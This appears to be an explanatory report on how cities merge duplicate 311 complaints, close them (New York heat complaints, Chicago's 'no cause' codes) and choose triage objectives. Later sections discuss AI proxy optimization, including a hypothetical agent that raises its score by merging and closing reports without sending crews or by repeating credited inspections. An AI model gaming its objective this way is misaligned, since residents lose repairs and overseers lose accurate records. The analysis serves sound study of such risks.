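A wrong match can do more harm on an emergency line. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate 911 calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is available, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Many drivers may call about one crash, so screening could free the line for other emergencies. But the AI could mistake a call about a second crash nearby for a duplicate, and the people in that crash may need an ambulance.

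False merges are also harder to notice than missed duplicates. A crew that finds a pothole already filled can record the wasted trip, but nobody visits an incident that was wrongly merged into another report. The resident may complain again, but the same rule may merge that complaint too. A manager who judges the software by how many records it removes would count every false merge as an improvement.

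When the match is uncertain, a city can link two nearby reports without merging them and send one crew to check both. This saves most of the second trip and still gets someone to the second incident if there is one.

### Why one radius can make more mistakes in some neighborhoods

Suppose software automatically merges a new report with any open report of the same type within 50 meters. If incidents are scattered at random, the Poisson formula used for reporting delays also works for areas. With D open incidents on record per square kilometer, the chance that at least one other lies within a radius r, in kilometers, is

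P = 1 − e^(−Dπr²)

The chance is about 15% at 20 open incidents per square kilometer and 54% at 100. A resident who reports a new pothole in the second neighborhood is therefore more than three times as likely to have it merged with a report of a different pothole, although the rule is the same everywhere.

A smaller radius would reduce these false merges but miss more real duplicates, because residents don't all put the map pin in the same place. The last column of this table assumes that pin errors follow a bell curve, with a typical error of 20 meters north–south and 20 meters east–west. All the figures are illustrations, not measurements from a city.

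| Radius | Another open incident in range, 20 per km² | Another open incident in range, 100 per km² | Real duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4% | 18% | 68% |
| 50 m | 15% | 54% | 21% |
| 100 m | 47% | 96% | Under 1% |
| 250 m | 98% | Nearly 100% | Almost none |

At 250 meters, FixMyStreet Pro's former radius, almost every new report in either neighborhood would have another incident in range. This is tolerable when a resident can review and reject the suggested matches, but automatic merging at that distance would wrongly combine many reports of separate incidents. No radius in the table keeps both kinds of mistake low in the denser neighborhood.

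Slow repairs make false merges more common because more incidents stay open. On average, the number of open incidents on record equals the number recorded each day times the number of days each stays open. Two neighborhoods may each have two newly reported potholes per square kilometer per day. If the city takes 10 days to fix them in one and 50 days in the other, they will have 20 and 100 open potholes per square kilometer. The neighborhood with slower service then gets more false merges, which can delay its repairs further. Under-reporting reduces false merges, because a new report can't be merged with an incident that nobody has reported.

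Comparing the wording as well as the distance may not fix this, since people often use the same few words for separate problems. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) describes 55 reports in the Eclipse bug database with identical titles and descriptions, "4.0 Porting Guide". Developers had marked only one as a duplicate. The reports concerned different parts of the software and had to reach different teams. Ten residents who type "street light out" may also mean ten different lights. A lamp post number would separate their reports better than any threshold.

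A city could use a smaller matching radius where open incidents are denser. It would then miss more duplicates in those places and send crews on more wasted trips there. For most kinds of street problem, that is better than mistakenly merging reports of separate problems, though it would use up some of the neighborhood's crew time.

### What a merge should keep

Even a correct merge can do harm if it discards information. Software developers debated this years before cities had AI agents. Many projects closed duplicate bug reports and ignored their contents, a practice that Bettenburg and colleagues criticized in 2008. They examined 16,511 primary reports from Eclipse and their 27,838 duplicates, and measured how much information the duplicates would add if developers merged them properly.

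On average, each group of duplicates added 1.4 new reporters. Including the duplicates raised the number of screenshots per bug from 0.14 to 0.29 and the number of stack traces from 0.50 to 1.42. Many of those traces repeated the same information, but for every 100 bugs, 28 traces pointed to new places in the code. Duplicates also showed that some bugs occurred on more operating systems or versions than the primary report mentioned.

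Including duplicates also improved automatic routing. A program that predicted which developer would fix a bug had the right person among its top five guesses 51% of the time when trained only on primary reports, and 56% when trained on duplicates as well. Adding the duplicates nearly tripled the number of training examples, so some of the gain may come simply from having more data. The researchers did not test whether the additional information sped up repairs, and they acknowledge that it could distract developers.

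*Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) suggests using duplicates to fill gaps in incomplete reports. In a city, this would help a crew that can't find the problem. If the primary report about a tree gives only the street, a duplicate may include a photo of the tree with a house number behind it.

For a 311 system, a merged record should keep at least the following.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
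| Number of distinct reporters | Two neighbors are two witnesses, but one neighbor who calls twice is one |
| Time of every report | The earliest sets the minimum age of the incident, later ones suggest that it continues, and the gaps between them help estimate the reporting rate |
| Unit numbers | Apartments at the same address may have separate problems |
| Photos | A later photo may show that the damage has got worse, or that it is a different incident |
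| New details | A fifth caller may be the first to mention sparks or a blocked wheelchair ramp |
| Contact routes | The city can tell everyone the outcome, and a crew has more people to ask for directions |

Counting reporters separately from reports prevents some obvious mistakes. One Eclipse user, probably a tester, filed 40 reports of a single bug within a minute. Another 521 duplicates were probably accidents, where someone pressed the submit button more than once. But repeat reports from one person can still be useful. One user filed a bug again after more than eight months because it was still a problem. Bettenburg and colleagues recommend giving people a way to renew an old report, so they can show that a problem persists without creating a duplicate. A city could offer the same option for a tree that is still leaning.

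The primary report is not always the oldest. In Eclipse, about 31% of primary reports were newer than at least one of their duplicates, often because developers kept whichever report was closest to a fix. If a city chose primary reports this way and measured response times from them, some response times would look shorter than they were. The city should measure from the earliest report in each group instead.

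Merges can also form chains, in which report A points to B and B points to C. Such chains affected about 7% of the Eclipse duplicates, and the longest had five links. Software has to follow the links to the end, or the first reporter may get updates from a record that nobody is working on. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends that each duplicate link to the related report, since the connection is hard to trace from the word "duplicate" alone.

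Some municipal software already keeps part of this information. Infor's *Adding an additional caller to a service request* describes separate entries for each caller's contact details and comments. Trimble's *Add an Incident to an Existing Service Request* explains that its software copies the new caller's questions and answers to the existing request. In SeeClickFix, staff can add the new person as a follower of the earlier request, according to CivicPlus' *Submit a New Request in the Internal System*. Followers receive updates, but adding a follower doesn't by itself preserve what that person saw.

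A city also needs a way to undo a merge. Trimble's *Move Calls to a Different Service Request* describes how staff can move a caller from one request to another. An automatic system should record the rule or similarity score behind each match, so that staff who find one false merge can look for others with the same cause.

If every report is kept, someone has to read them all. Hao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are duplicates really harmful?*, note that duplicates help developers but take a long time to read, and they study automatic summaries as a solution. A language model could summarize 34 reports about a water fountain in one sentence. But TickIt's summaries describe what the tickets have in common, and the most important detail may appear in only one report. If 33 people write that the fountain is dry and one writes that water is running into an electrical box, the crew needs to see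 that message.

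## What happens to a report once it is merged

After a merge, several people are waiting for news of one record. The city still has to decide when to close each person's report, and the easiest rule is to close the whole group when it closes the primary record. New York's housing agency followed that rule for heat and hot water complaints until October 2026.

### The New York cold spell

New York City's Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) merged only complaints about heat and hot water. When several tenants in a building reported having no heat or hot water, HPD treated the first complaint as primary and marked the rest as duplicates. Inspectors went to the first tenant's apartment and tried the others only if they couldn't reach that tenant. If the first tenant said the heat was adequate, HPD closed all the duplicates with the same result, according to the City of New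 York's *Rental Ripoff Recap* (2026), a report on public hearings for renters.

From January 25 to February 2, 2026, the temperature in New York stayed below freezing, and HPD received more than 30,000 no-heat complaints. City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of 'No Heat' Complaints* (2026) found that the agency had marked 21,247 of them, or 58%, as duplicates, which implies a total of about 36,600. HPD closed nearly 10,000 of the duplicates after phoning someone in the building and before sending an inspector. It closed about 11,000 more after other contact with the building, which could have been a call or a visit. Eleven duplicates were still open when the article appeared in April.

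About 4% of the complaints from those nine days (1,381) led to a violation. Roughly 2,000 more led to an inspection but no violation, so about two in five inspected complaints led to a violation. The rate among the duplicates was probably lower, because a phone call settles many cases in which the heat is back. But if only one duplicate in 20 came from an apartment that was still cold, HPD closed more than 1,000 complaints too early. The number of households would be smaller, since some tenants called repeatedly. Tenants at 707 East 242nd Street in the Bronx called more than 150 times in the nine days, and City Limits does not separate repeat calls from calls by different neighbors.

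Nicole Gallan lives in one of the apartments, at 155 Linden Boulevard in Flatbush, Brooklyn, where tenants called 311 about the heat 160 times in a week and a half. Gallan said an inspector had measured 43 degrees in her apartment, according to City Limits' *Amid NYC Cold Snap, Tenants Report Most 'No Heat' Complaints on Record*. But HPD closed the complaints from her apartment after another tenant said by phone that the heat was back. That tenant may well have been right. After City Limits wrote about the apartment, HPD returned and found that the building's heat was back on but a broken radiator was keeping Gallan's bedroom below the legal minimum, and it issued two violations.

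Gallan and her neighbor had both lost heat in the same building, so grouping their complaints was reasonable, and a better matching method would not have helped her. The mistake came later, when HPD accepted an answer about one apartment as an answer about another.

That mistake becomes more likely as more people complain. Suppose that after a boiler restarts, each apartment with a duplicate complaint has a chance q of still being cold for some reason of its own. With duplicates from n apartments, the chance that the city closes at least one too early is

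1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5%, the chance is about 10% with two duplicates and 64% with 20. Tenants are therefore most likely to lose an inspection under this rule in large buildings where many of them call. City Limits does not break down the duplicates by neighborhood, but such buildings are likely to be in the areas where heat complaints cluster. According to a 2025 update on heat enforcement by the New York City Comptroller's Office, those areas are the Bronx, northern Manhattan and central Brooklyn, and 90% of residents in the five districts with the most complaints are people of color.

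The closing dates can also mislead researchers such as Boxer and colleagues, who used them to estimate how long heating problems lasted. The closing date for Gallan's bedroom would have been too early. Underestimating how long a problem lasted tends to make tenants look quicker to complain than they were.

### HPD's reasons, and where they fail

HPD defended the rule as a way to manage the large number of complaints. The city received nearly 80,000 calls about heat and hot water in January 2026, the most in any month since it began keeping records in 2010. The agency said it had closed more than 80,000 heat and hot water problems in 18,000 buildings that month and issued 3,100 violations for lack of heat.

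During the cold spell, HPD marked about 2,400 complaints a day as duplicates, more than the roughly 2,000 inspections it has attempted on an average day in recent years for housing problems of every kind. Even without the repeat calls, visiting every apartment with a complaint would have required far more inspectors or made other tenants wait longer. Some of those tenants live in buildings where only one person called, perhaps because the neighbors don't know about 311 or fear the landlord.

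HPD also argued for phoning before visiting. Cea Weaver, who directs the Mayor's Office to Protect Tenants, told City Limits that when a tenant reports no heat, it is appropriate for HPD to call the owner first, since the owner can turn it back on. Records of complaints that HPD cleared by phone can therefore understate what it did. The owner's ability to restore heat is a good reason to call them first, but it does not justify letting the owner or one tenant decide when everyone's complaint is closed.

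The rule's other justification was that when one boiler heats a whole building, a single inspection can reveal a failure that affects everyone. But more apartments now have their own electric heating units, and one can fail while the unit next door works. According to City Limits, these systems will probably spread as owners prepare for Local Law 97, which fines buildings for excess emissions. Gallan's broken radiator shows that this reasoning can fail in an older building too. Kenny Burgos, who heads a landlords' group, said that older systems sometimes overheat the upper floors and leave other apartments cooler.

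The time of day causes a similar problem. Some landlords run the heat during the day, when inspectors come, and turn it off at night. A neighbor asked at two in the afternoon may correctly say that the radiators are warm, even if they are cold at two in the morning.

### What earlier audits found

In a September 2020 audit, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli concluded that HPD had left some tenants' heat and hot water complaints unanswered because it mistook them for duplicates, City Limits reported in 2022. The audit put the number at "hundreds, possibly thousands." The audit covered complaints from July 2017 to June 2019.

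Those were false merges, whereas Gallan's complaint met HPD's definition of a duplicate. Tenants made about 163,000 heat complaints a year between 2017 and 2021, so 3,000 wrong matches over the two audited years would be about 1% of them. The rule for closing correctly matched complaints may have affected many more people, although most of them probably had heat again.

The City Comptroller's update reports that in the 2022 to 2024 heat seasons, HPD closed 15% of heat complaints, about 30,600 a year, after "a tenant in the building" said the heat was back. Another 56% were recorded as closed after the tenant who complained confirmed it. The update does not examine duplicates separately, but HPD gave them the same result as the primary complaint, so some of those confirmations may also have come from a different apartment.

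A tenant whose complaint closes without an inspection also loses a chance to have the landlord cited for a violation. HPD needs a violation before it can make an emergency repair and bill the landlord, or seek civil penalties. Jared Riser, a lawyer who helps tenants sue for repairs, described closed complaints as dead ends and said a violation gives him much more to work with.

The City Comptroller identified 901 buildings where tenants had complained about heat more than five times in each of seven heat seasons. In a fifth of them, HPD had issued no violations and taken no other enforcement action in that time. Complaints closed without an inspection might explain some of these cases, but inspectors may also have come when the heat was on or failed to get in. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

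### New York's new rule

In October 2026, HPD stopped treating complaints from different apartments as duplicates. Inspectors must now try to inspect every apartment that files a complaint under its own number. *Mamdani says NYC will investigate every tenant heat complaint starting this October* (Gonella, 2026) connects the change to the City Limits investigation and to what tenants told Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration at the hearings.

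Several complaints from one apartment still count as duplicates until HPD closes the first. An anonymous complaint also counts as a duplicate if another tenant in the building has given an apartment number. This is convenient for inspectors, who can't knock on the door of an unknown apartment. But many tenants complain anonymously because they fear retaliation, and a landlord receives an automated call whenever someone in the building complains about heat. One person at the Bronx hearing described a landlord who intimidates tenants without legal immigration status. Those tenants may have to give up their anonymity to get an inspection.

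HPD plans to monitor response times, since the new rule requires more inspections. The city hopes to recover some of the time by dealing with all the apartments in a building at once and returning less often. This could work, because an inspector already in the building needs only a few more minutes to try the next door, but it depends on tenants being home. HPD closed about 3,300 complaints from the cold spell because an inspector could not get into the building or the apartment.

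### What an AI agent would inherit

HPD used an administrative procedure, not an AI agent, to decide which heat complaints to merge or close. Its inspectors do use an app whose algorithm chooses their next stop from the outstanding complaints, based on urgency and distance. Once HPD had closed the complaints from Gallan's apartment, the algorithm would not have sent anyone there.

An agent with the same rule would inherit the assumption that one tenant can answer for all the others. It could also apply the rule faster and to many more types of complaint. HPD's process was already quick at times. Weaver saw a heat complaint closed as a duplicate four minutes after the tenant made it. She thought recording duplicates might make sense for efficiency, but criticized the message to tenants, which gave no reason for closing the complaint.

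An agent could also make a more careful rule practical. HPD asked one person per group largely to save staff time, but software could message all 20 tenants in their own languages within a minute. Whether the software closes cold apartments' complaints more quickly or finds those apartments more reliably depends on what the city tells it to accept as proof.

### How Chicago closes duplicates

In Chicago, problems often begin when the software misses a duplicate. Field crews have no "duplicate" option when they close a work order, and the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found in February 2026 that each department had developed its own workaround.

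| Department | How staff close a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Streets and Sanitation | Mark it "already completed" or cancel a work order |
| Transportation | Cancel the request or mark it "problem already addressed" |
| Buildings | Mark it "no cause" |
| Animal Care and Control | Mark it "no cause" |

The city does not tell residents when it classifies their report as a duplicate. Someone who reports a dangerous porch may therefore learn only that there was "no cause", even though an inspector confirmed the danger after a neighbor reported it. One respondent to the auditors' survey wrote of such results, "It makes me feel like I'm being told I made something up."

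The survey drew just over 100 responses, mostly from people who chose to take part, so it can't show how common this reaction is. But staff for city council members described similar complaints, and some residents said unclear results had discouraged them from using 311. The auditors warned that services could become less equal if frustrated people stopped reporting. So a bad closing message could lower a neighborhood's reporting rate for years.

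The "no cause" label also distorts the records that a city might use to train an agent. Suppose five people report the same porch, the software fails to link their reports, and the inspector confirms a violation. If staff attach the violation to the first report and mark the other four "no cause", 80% of the complaints about the porch will appear groundless. With ten reports, the figure would be 90%. An agent trained on such records to decide which complaints deserve an inspection could learn that a problem reported by many people is probably not real.

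A rule that penalizes unconfirmed complaints would make the same error. The bill on "harassed" properties now before the New York City Council counts anonymous complaints that inspectors could not substantiate. If agencies coded duplicates the way Chicago's Buildings department does, three tenants reporting one real violation could help get their building labeled "harassed."

Chicago's 311 managers agreed to create a "duplicate" outcome for all work orders. They said this would depend on a working group, funding, changes by the software vendor and new training materials, and gave no completion date. They also agreed to explain more clearly that repeated reports don't speed up the response. Under that policy, someone whose problem gets worse needs another way to tell the department, because a second report may only be merged into the first or come back as "cancelled".

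### The bills against closing duplicates

Council Member Eric Dinowitz has twice introduced a bill to stop New York agencies from closing a request "on the sole basis" that it is a duplicate. *Int. No. 744*, by Dinowitz, Powers and Ariola, defined a duplicate as a request for the same action, or about the same circumstances in the same location, as an earlier one. Dinowitz presented the bill at a hearing on September 19, 2024, along with one to require customer satisfaction surveys for 311 (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Eric Dinowitz presents three bills to improve city services*, 2024).

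The 2024 bill did not become law. Dinowitz reintroduced it on January 29, 2026, in the middle of the cold spell. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 176* (2026) lists the bill as in the Committee on Governmental Operations, State & Federal Legislation.

The words "sole basis" would limit what the bill could do. The bill would probably have prevented the closure after four minutes that Weaver described. It might not have helped Gallan, because HPD could say that it closed her complaints after learning that the building had heat again, not solely because they were duplicates. "The same location" could also mean either a building or an apartment, and the heat case depended on that difference. A stronger version would require the agency to have evidence about the particular problem in each report.

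HPD's argument about volume is a reasonable objection to any such bill, particularly for outdoor problems. Nobody benefits if a city sends 34 crews to one broken water fountain because 34 people reported it. But the bill's text does not require a separate visit for each report. An agency could link all 34 reports to one work order and keep them all open until it has repaired the fountain.

A separate bill, *NYC Council Introduction 852* (2026), would require 311 to tell residents when an agency is unable to resolve a request, and to develop ways of providing proof of action when an agency does resolve one. Council Member Nantasha Williams introduced it in April. A photo of the street would be enough to show that a pothole had been filled, but proof for a heat complaint would have to come from the apartment the complaint was about.

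### Choosing when to close

Suppose 20 tenants in one building report that they have no heat. The boiler comes back on, but one of the 20 apartments stays cold because of a broken radiator. The city could use any of these rules:

| Rule | What the city does | What happens to the cold apartment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close all with the primary | Asks one tenant | The city has a 5% chance of asking the right tenant; otherwise that tenant must complain again | One call |
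| Link and keep open | Keeps each report open until it has evidence about that apartment | It stays on the city's list | Up to 20 checks, and old reports may pile up |
| Close after each reporter confirms | Asks all 20 tenants | The city finds it if that tenant answers | Messages to everyone, and a decision about those who don't answer |

Closing all the duplicates with the primary report works well when one repair solves the problem for everyone. If a crew removes a fallen tree and photographs the clear sidewalk, the city doesn't need to ask each person who reported it whether it is gone. But the evidence that the problem is fixed should come from the site. A crew that finds nothing at the address in the primary report should check the duplicates before closing the group.

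Linking reports and keeping each one open is safer for problems inside homes. The main danger is that nobody follows up on them. The list would then fill with heat complaints from tenants whose heat came back weeks ago, making it hard to find the few who are still cold. Staff would also be tempted to close all the reports at once. Each open report therefore needs a date for its next check and a person responsible for it.

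How fair it is to ask every reporter to confirm a repair depends on how the city treats those who don't answer. If 12 of the 20 tenants answer and all are equally likely to do so, there is a 40% chance that the cold apartment is among the eight that don't. A city that treats silence as proof of a repair would then miss it. If tenants who work nights or read little English answer less often, the missed apartments will more often be theirs. New York already has a similar rule for inspections. When nobody lets the inspector in, HPD closes the complaint and does not follow up unless a tenant complains again. It closed 17% of heat complaints this way in the 2022 to 2024 seasons, up from 13% in the previous five seasons.

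The opposite default, visiting everyone who doesn't answer, would mostly send inspectors to warm apartments. If 5% of the silent apartments are still cold, visiting them all is worthwhile only if the harm of leaving one cold is more than 20 times the cost of a trip. That is plausible during a week of frost with a child in the apartment, and more so if an inspector is already in the building. A visit would be hard to justify for a dripping tap. A city could therefore treat silence as confirmation that a minor problem is fixed, and send an inspector when the problem is dangerous.

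Sensors can reduce the need to ask tenants about their heat. HPD has a program that requires owners of buildings with persistent heat problems to install sensors that record the temperature and time. The readings can show when a landlord turns off the heat at night, even if no one answers the phone. The city selects only 50 buildings a year for the program, so most tenants still have to rely on calls and inspections.

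Under any of these rules, a tenant should be able to dispute a closure by replying to the message that announces it, and the reply should reopen the original report with its original date. Otherwise the records will show that a tenant who has been cold for two weeks first complained this morning, and the new report may be marked as a duplicate of a neighbor's.

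## Choosing what the triage system ranks by

After a city matches duplicate complaints and closes the incidents it has dealt with, it has to decide the order in which crews handle the rest. Dispatchers can set that order by judgment, but software needs an objective. A poorly chosen objective can move services between neighborhoods even if the software works as its designers intended.

### What the city wants and what its records contain

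Suppose that each incident i does harm at a steady rate sᵢ per day until a crew repairs it. Then

total harm = Σ sᵢ × (rᵢ + cᵢ)

where rᵢ is the number of days before anyone reports the incident, cᵢ is the number of days from the first report to the repair, and Σ means adding up over all incidents, including those that nobody reports.

The city's records contain cᵢ but not rᵢ, and nothing about unreported incidents. They indicate the severity sᵢ only roughly, through the category, the wording and sometimes an inspector's score. Programmers therefore have to build an objective from what the records contain, mainly the number of reports, their dates, and outcomes such as closures and violations.

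If the city knew how severe each incident was, ranking would be fairly simple. The city can't undo the harm from past delays, so it should start with the repairs that prevent the most harm per hour of crew time. Suppose a hanging limb does 6 units of harm an hour and takes two hours to remove, while a leaning tree does 12 units an hour and takes eight hours. The total harm is 6 × 2 + 12 × 10 = 132 units if the crew removes the limb first, and 12 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 156 units if it removes the tree first.

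This calculation doesn't include the number of reports or their age, which are useful only as evidence of severity or of damage that gets worse with time. Reordering the queue does nothing for unreported incidents, which the city can find only by sending someone to look.

### Five common objectives

Each of the usual substitutes for harm can improve while harm stays the same or increases.

| Objective | What can improve it without reducing harm | Who tends to lose |
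|---|---|---|
| Most reports first | Working on problems with many repeat calls | Areas where people report slowly, and homes with hidden problems |
| Oldest report first | Clearing old minor requests while newer dangerous ones wait | Areas where people report slowly, because the clock starts late |
| Fast closure | Closing records without a repair, or choosing easy jobs | Areas with large repairs or buildings that are hard to enter |
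| Tickets closed per crew | Choosing short jobs close together, or counting each duplicate | Spread-out areas, and those with few duplicates |
| Predicted violation | Visiting places where inspectors issue many violations | Areas with lenient inspectors or few past inspections |

Serving the oldest report first prevents people from jumping the queue by calling again, but a report can be much newer than the problem. In Liu and colleagues' main model, a hazardous tree in Queens would join the queue about two days later, on average, than one in Manhattan that began to lean on the same day, and it would stay behind. The rule also doesn't account for urgency, so a faded sign reported last week goes ahead of a hanging limb reported this morning.

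A city can unintentionally lower its median closing time by closing duplicate reports, even if repairs get no faster. If it takes 10 days to complete each of ten repairs but closes 11 duplicates within minutes, the median for all 21 records is a few minutes. Duplicates also distort counts of tickets closed per crew. In the example of neighborhoods A and B, both had 63 recorded incidents, but A's residents had sent 100 reports and B's 146. If every report counts as a ticket, a crew that repairs all the recorded incidents in B gets credit for 46% more tickets than one that does the same in A.

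Some managers might try to solve this by giving a little credit for an inspection and more for a repair. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how that can go wrong. In the example, the objective includes a small reward for an instrumental goal, a step that is useful only because it leads to the real goal. Under certain conditions, the highest-scoring policy stays at that step and never reaches the real goal. An agent that earned credit for inspections could likewise keep sending inspectors to a tree that needs a crew, if inspections were quick enough.

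Predicted violations can also mislead, as Chicago's restaurant inspections show, even though they seem a better objective because an inspector has to confirm the problem. In 2015, the city and its partners built a model to decide which routine food inspections should come first. It used data from 18,000 past inspections to predict where inspectors would find a critical violation, the kind most likely to make people ill. In a test on two months of data, inspectors would have found these violations an average of seven days sooner by following the model's schedule instead of the actual one.

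Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, broke the result down by region. Under the actual schedule, all nine regions of Chicago had waited about equally long. Under the model's schedule, four regions had their violations found sooner than the city average, while two waited at least 10 days longer than average, mainly because the model took account of who would inspect each restaurant. One group of inspectors found critical violations on 41% of visits and another on 2.5%. The gap remained when the researchers compared restaurants that more than one group had visited, so it came mostly from the inspectors. The model's schedule put the strict inspectors' visits first, so violations in their regions were found sooner.

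In *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) had already pointed out that a restaurant's predicted risk could rise because of its inspector, even if the restaurant had passed its last inspection. They advised the city to stop measuring success by the share of visits where inspectors find a violation. Singh and colleagues found that hiding the inspector's identity from the model, or reordering each inspector's own list instead of the whole city's, reduced the regional gaps more than retraining the model to be fair.

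Even a system that predicted violations perfectly might not predict harm. Singh and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study in which restaurants with worse inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks of illness, and a Miami–Dade study that found no correlation. Housing inspectors in New York mostly visit after a complaint, so recorded violations also depend on who complained. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening possible breaches of environmental law, avoids using complaints as training labels for similar reasons. It cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints and the number of complaints varied with income and internet access.

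### Unequal proxies in health care and policing

A well-known example of a proxy that disadvantaged one group comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial programs to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

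*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. It also cites industry estimates that programs of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The 46.5% figure describes only one of those programs.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. Checking the accuracy of its predictions would therefore not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed the standard checks of whether a measure is valid. A city could make the same mistake with a model that forecasts complaints. Even if the model predicted next month's complaints perfectly in every neighborhood, crews would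 still go where people call most.

A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested a method for catching such a proxy before anyone uses it. The method compares possible targets, including total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and helps select the least biased. It needed data from only 1,024 patients, or 3% of what was available. A city could try something similar by having inspectors score a sample of incidents, then checking whether equally dangerous ones in different neighborhoods get the same rank under each objective.

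Crime reports are closer to 311 reports than medical costs are, since both kinds of report depend on whether someone contacts the authorities. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime during the half-year and whether they had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18% had been victims and 13% of those had reported it, so reports came from about 2.3% of residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it, so reports came from about 3.6%. Police records would make Kennedy look more dangerous, although a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

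The researchers simulated six years of crime at these rates and trained a model similar to a commercial policing product on the reported crimes. Each day, the model chose the 50 one-kilometer squares where it expected the most crime. In Usaquén, it chose on average 20.4% of the correct number of squares, compared with 126.1% in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen. A simple moving average of past reports gave similar results, so the bias did not depend on a complicated model.

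When the researchers divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate, the model chose closer to the right number of squares in each district, but often the wrong ones. This is because multiplying every forecast in a district by the same amount cannot account for where in the district the missing crimes occurred. A city that adjusted its complaint counts by district might likewise send the right number of crews to each district, but to the wrong streets.

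These figures come from simulated crimes, and the size of the gaps would differ in another city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates Baltimore but gives little help on that point, because it used one reporting probability for every neighborhood. It lists this as a limitation. Residents may not want more patrols, but hardly anyone objects to a working street light, so it is clearer for 311 services than for policing that districts that report less would lose.

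### When software pursues a proxy too far

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimizing an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past some point increasing one means reducing another. A machine optimizes a fixed proxy that includes some of the features and omits at least one.

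"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could still take resources from that feature and raise its score. The main theorem assumes that for any level of utility u, the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than u. Then, for any u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility to u or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

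That last requirement is important, as Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows with a small example. Translated to a city, let x be the benefit from answering reports and y the benefit from scheduled inspections, which find problems nobody has reported. The total benefit is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A department that optimizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If it started at 3 and 3, the total benefit falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at 2 and 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, although the best possible result is about 6.64. Optimizing a proxy can therefore improve a badly run service but make a balanced one worse. Neth suggests a simpler condition for harm, that the starting state is better than any state in which some omitted feature is at its minimum.

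An objective that covers every outcome can still be unsafe if it misvalues one of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that controls two railroad switches. It assigns three of the four possible settings the same value people do, but assigns the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If the machine is powerful enough to bring about the outcome it ranks highest, it will cause the collision. The result shows that such an error is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. In a triage system, the equivalent might be a score that treats every outcome sensibly except "closed as duplicate", which it counts as a successful repair.

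The theorems describe what happens in the long run under strong optimization, so they don't imply that sorting a list by report count will lead to disaster. An agent that only reorders a queue can do no more than redirect the available crews. The risk increases if the agent also merges and closes reports, because it can then improve its score without sending out a crew.

The suggested remedies apply fairly well to city services. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears in their model if the machine has to leave the omitted features unchanged. A city could set aside a fixed number of crew hours for scheduled inspections that the agent can't reassign. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose updating the proxy regularly, but Neth objects that this requires measuring the very features that people left out because they were hard to measure. He prefers to stop optimizing when things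 get worse. To tell when that happens, a city needs some information besides complaints, since an area where residents give up on 311 looks as if it is improving.

Cross and colleagues favor limiting how hard a machine optimizes, for example by having it choose among the best few percent of options instead of always taking the top one. This could work for routine repairs, where the scores are too rough to separate the top candidates, but it would be a bad way to handle possible gas leaks.

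### How neglect can lower an area's rank

The order in which a city inspects places also affects its future records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2017) describes this with one officer and two regions. Each day, the officer visits one region, chosen at random with odds based on past crime counts. Any crimes the officer discovers there add to that region's count, while the other region's count stays the same.

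A simplified example with building inspections shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a city makes 100 inspections a year across two districts, divided in proportion to the violations found in each the previous year. If problems are equally common in both but the first district starts with 60 inspections, it will produce 60% of the violations on average and get 60 inspections again, so the unequal start persists. Now suppose the inspections start out equal, but a visit finds a violation 55% of the time in the first district and 45% in the second. The ratio of the first district's inspections to the second's grows by about 22% each year, and after ten years the first district gets about 88 of the 100, far out of proportion to the real difference between the districts.

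Repairs can weaken this loop. A filled pothole produces no more reports, so an area that gets good service may drop in the ranking and let others move up. If the city ranks by report count, a neglected incident also gathers duplicates until it reaches the top. In the simple reporting model, an incident with a reporting rate of 0.2 per day has an average of three reports 10 days after the first one, including the first. At a rate of 0.1 per day, this takes 20 days, so residents who report slowly wait longer but still get served eventually.

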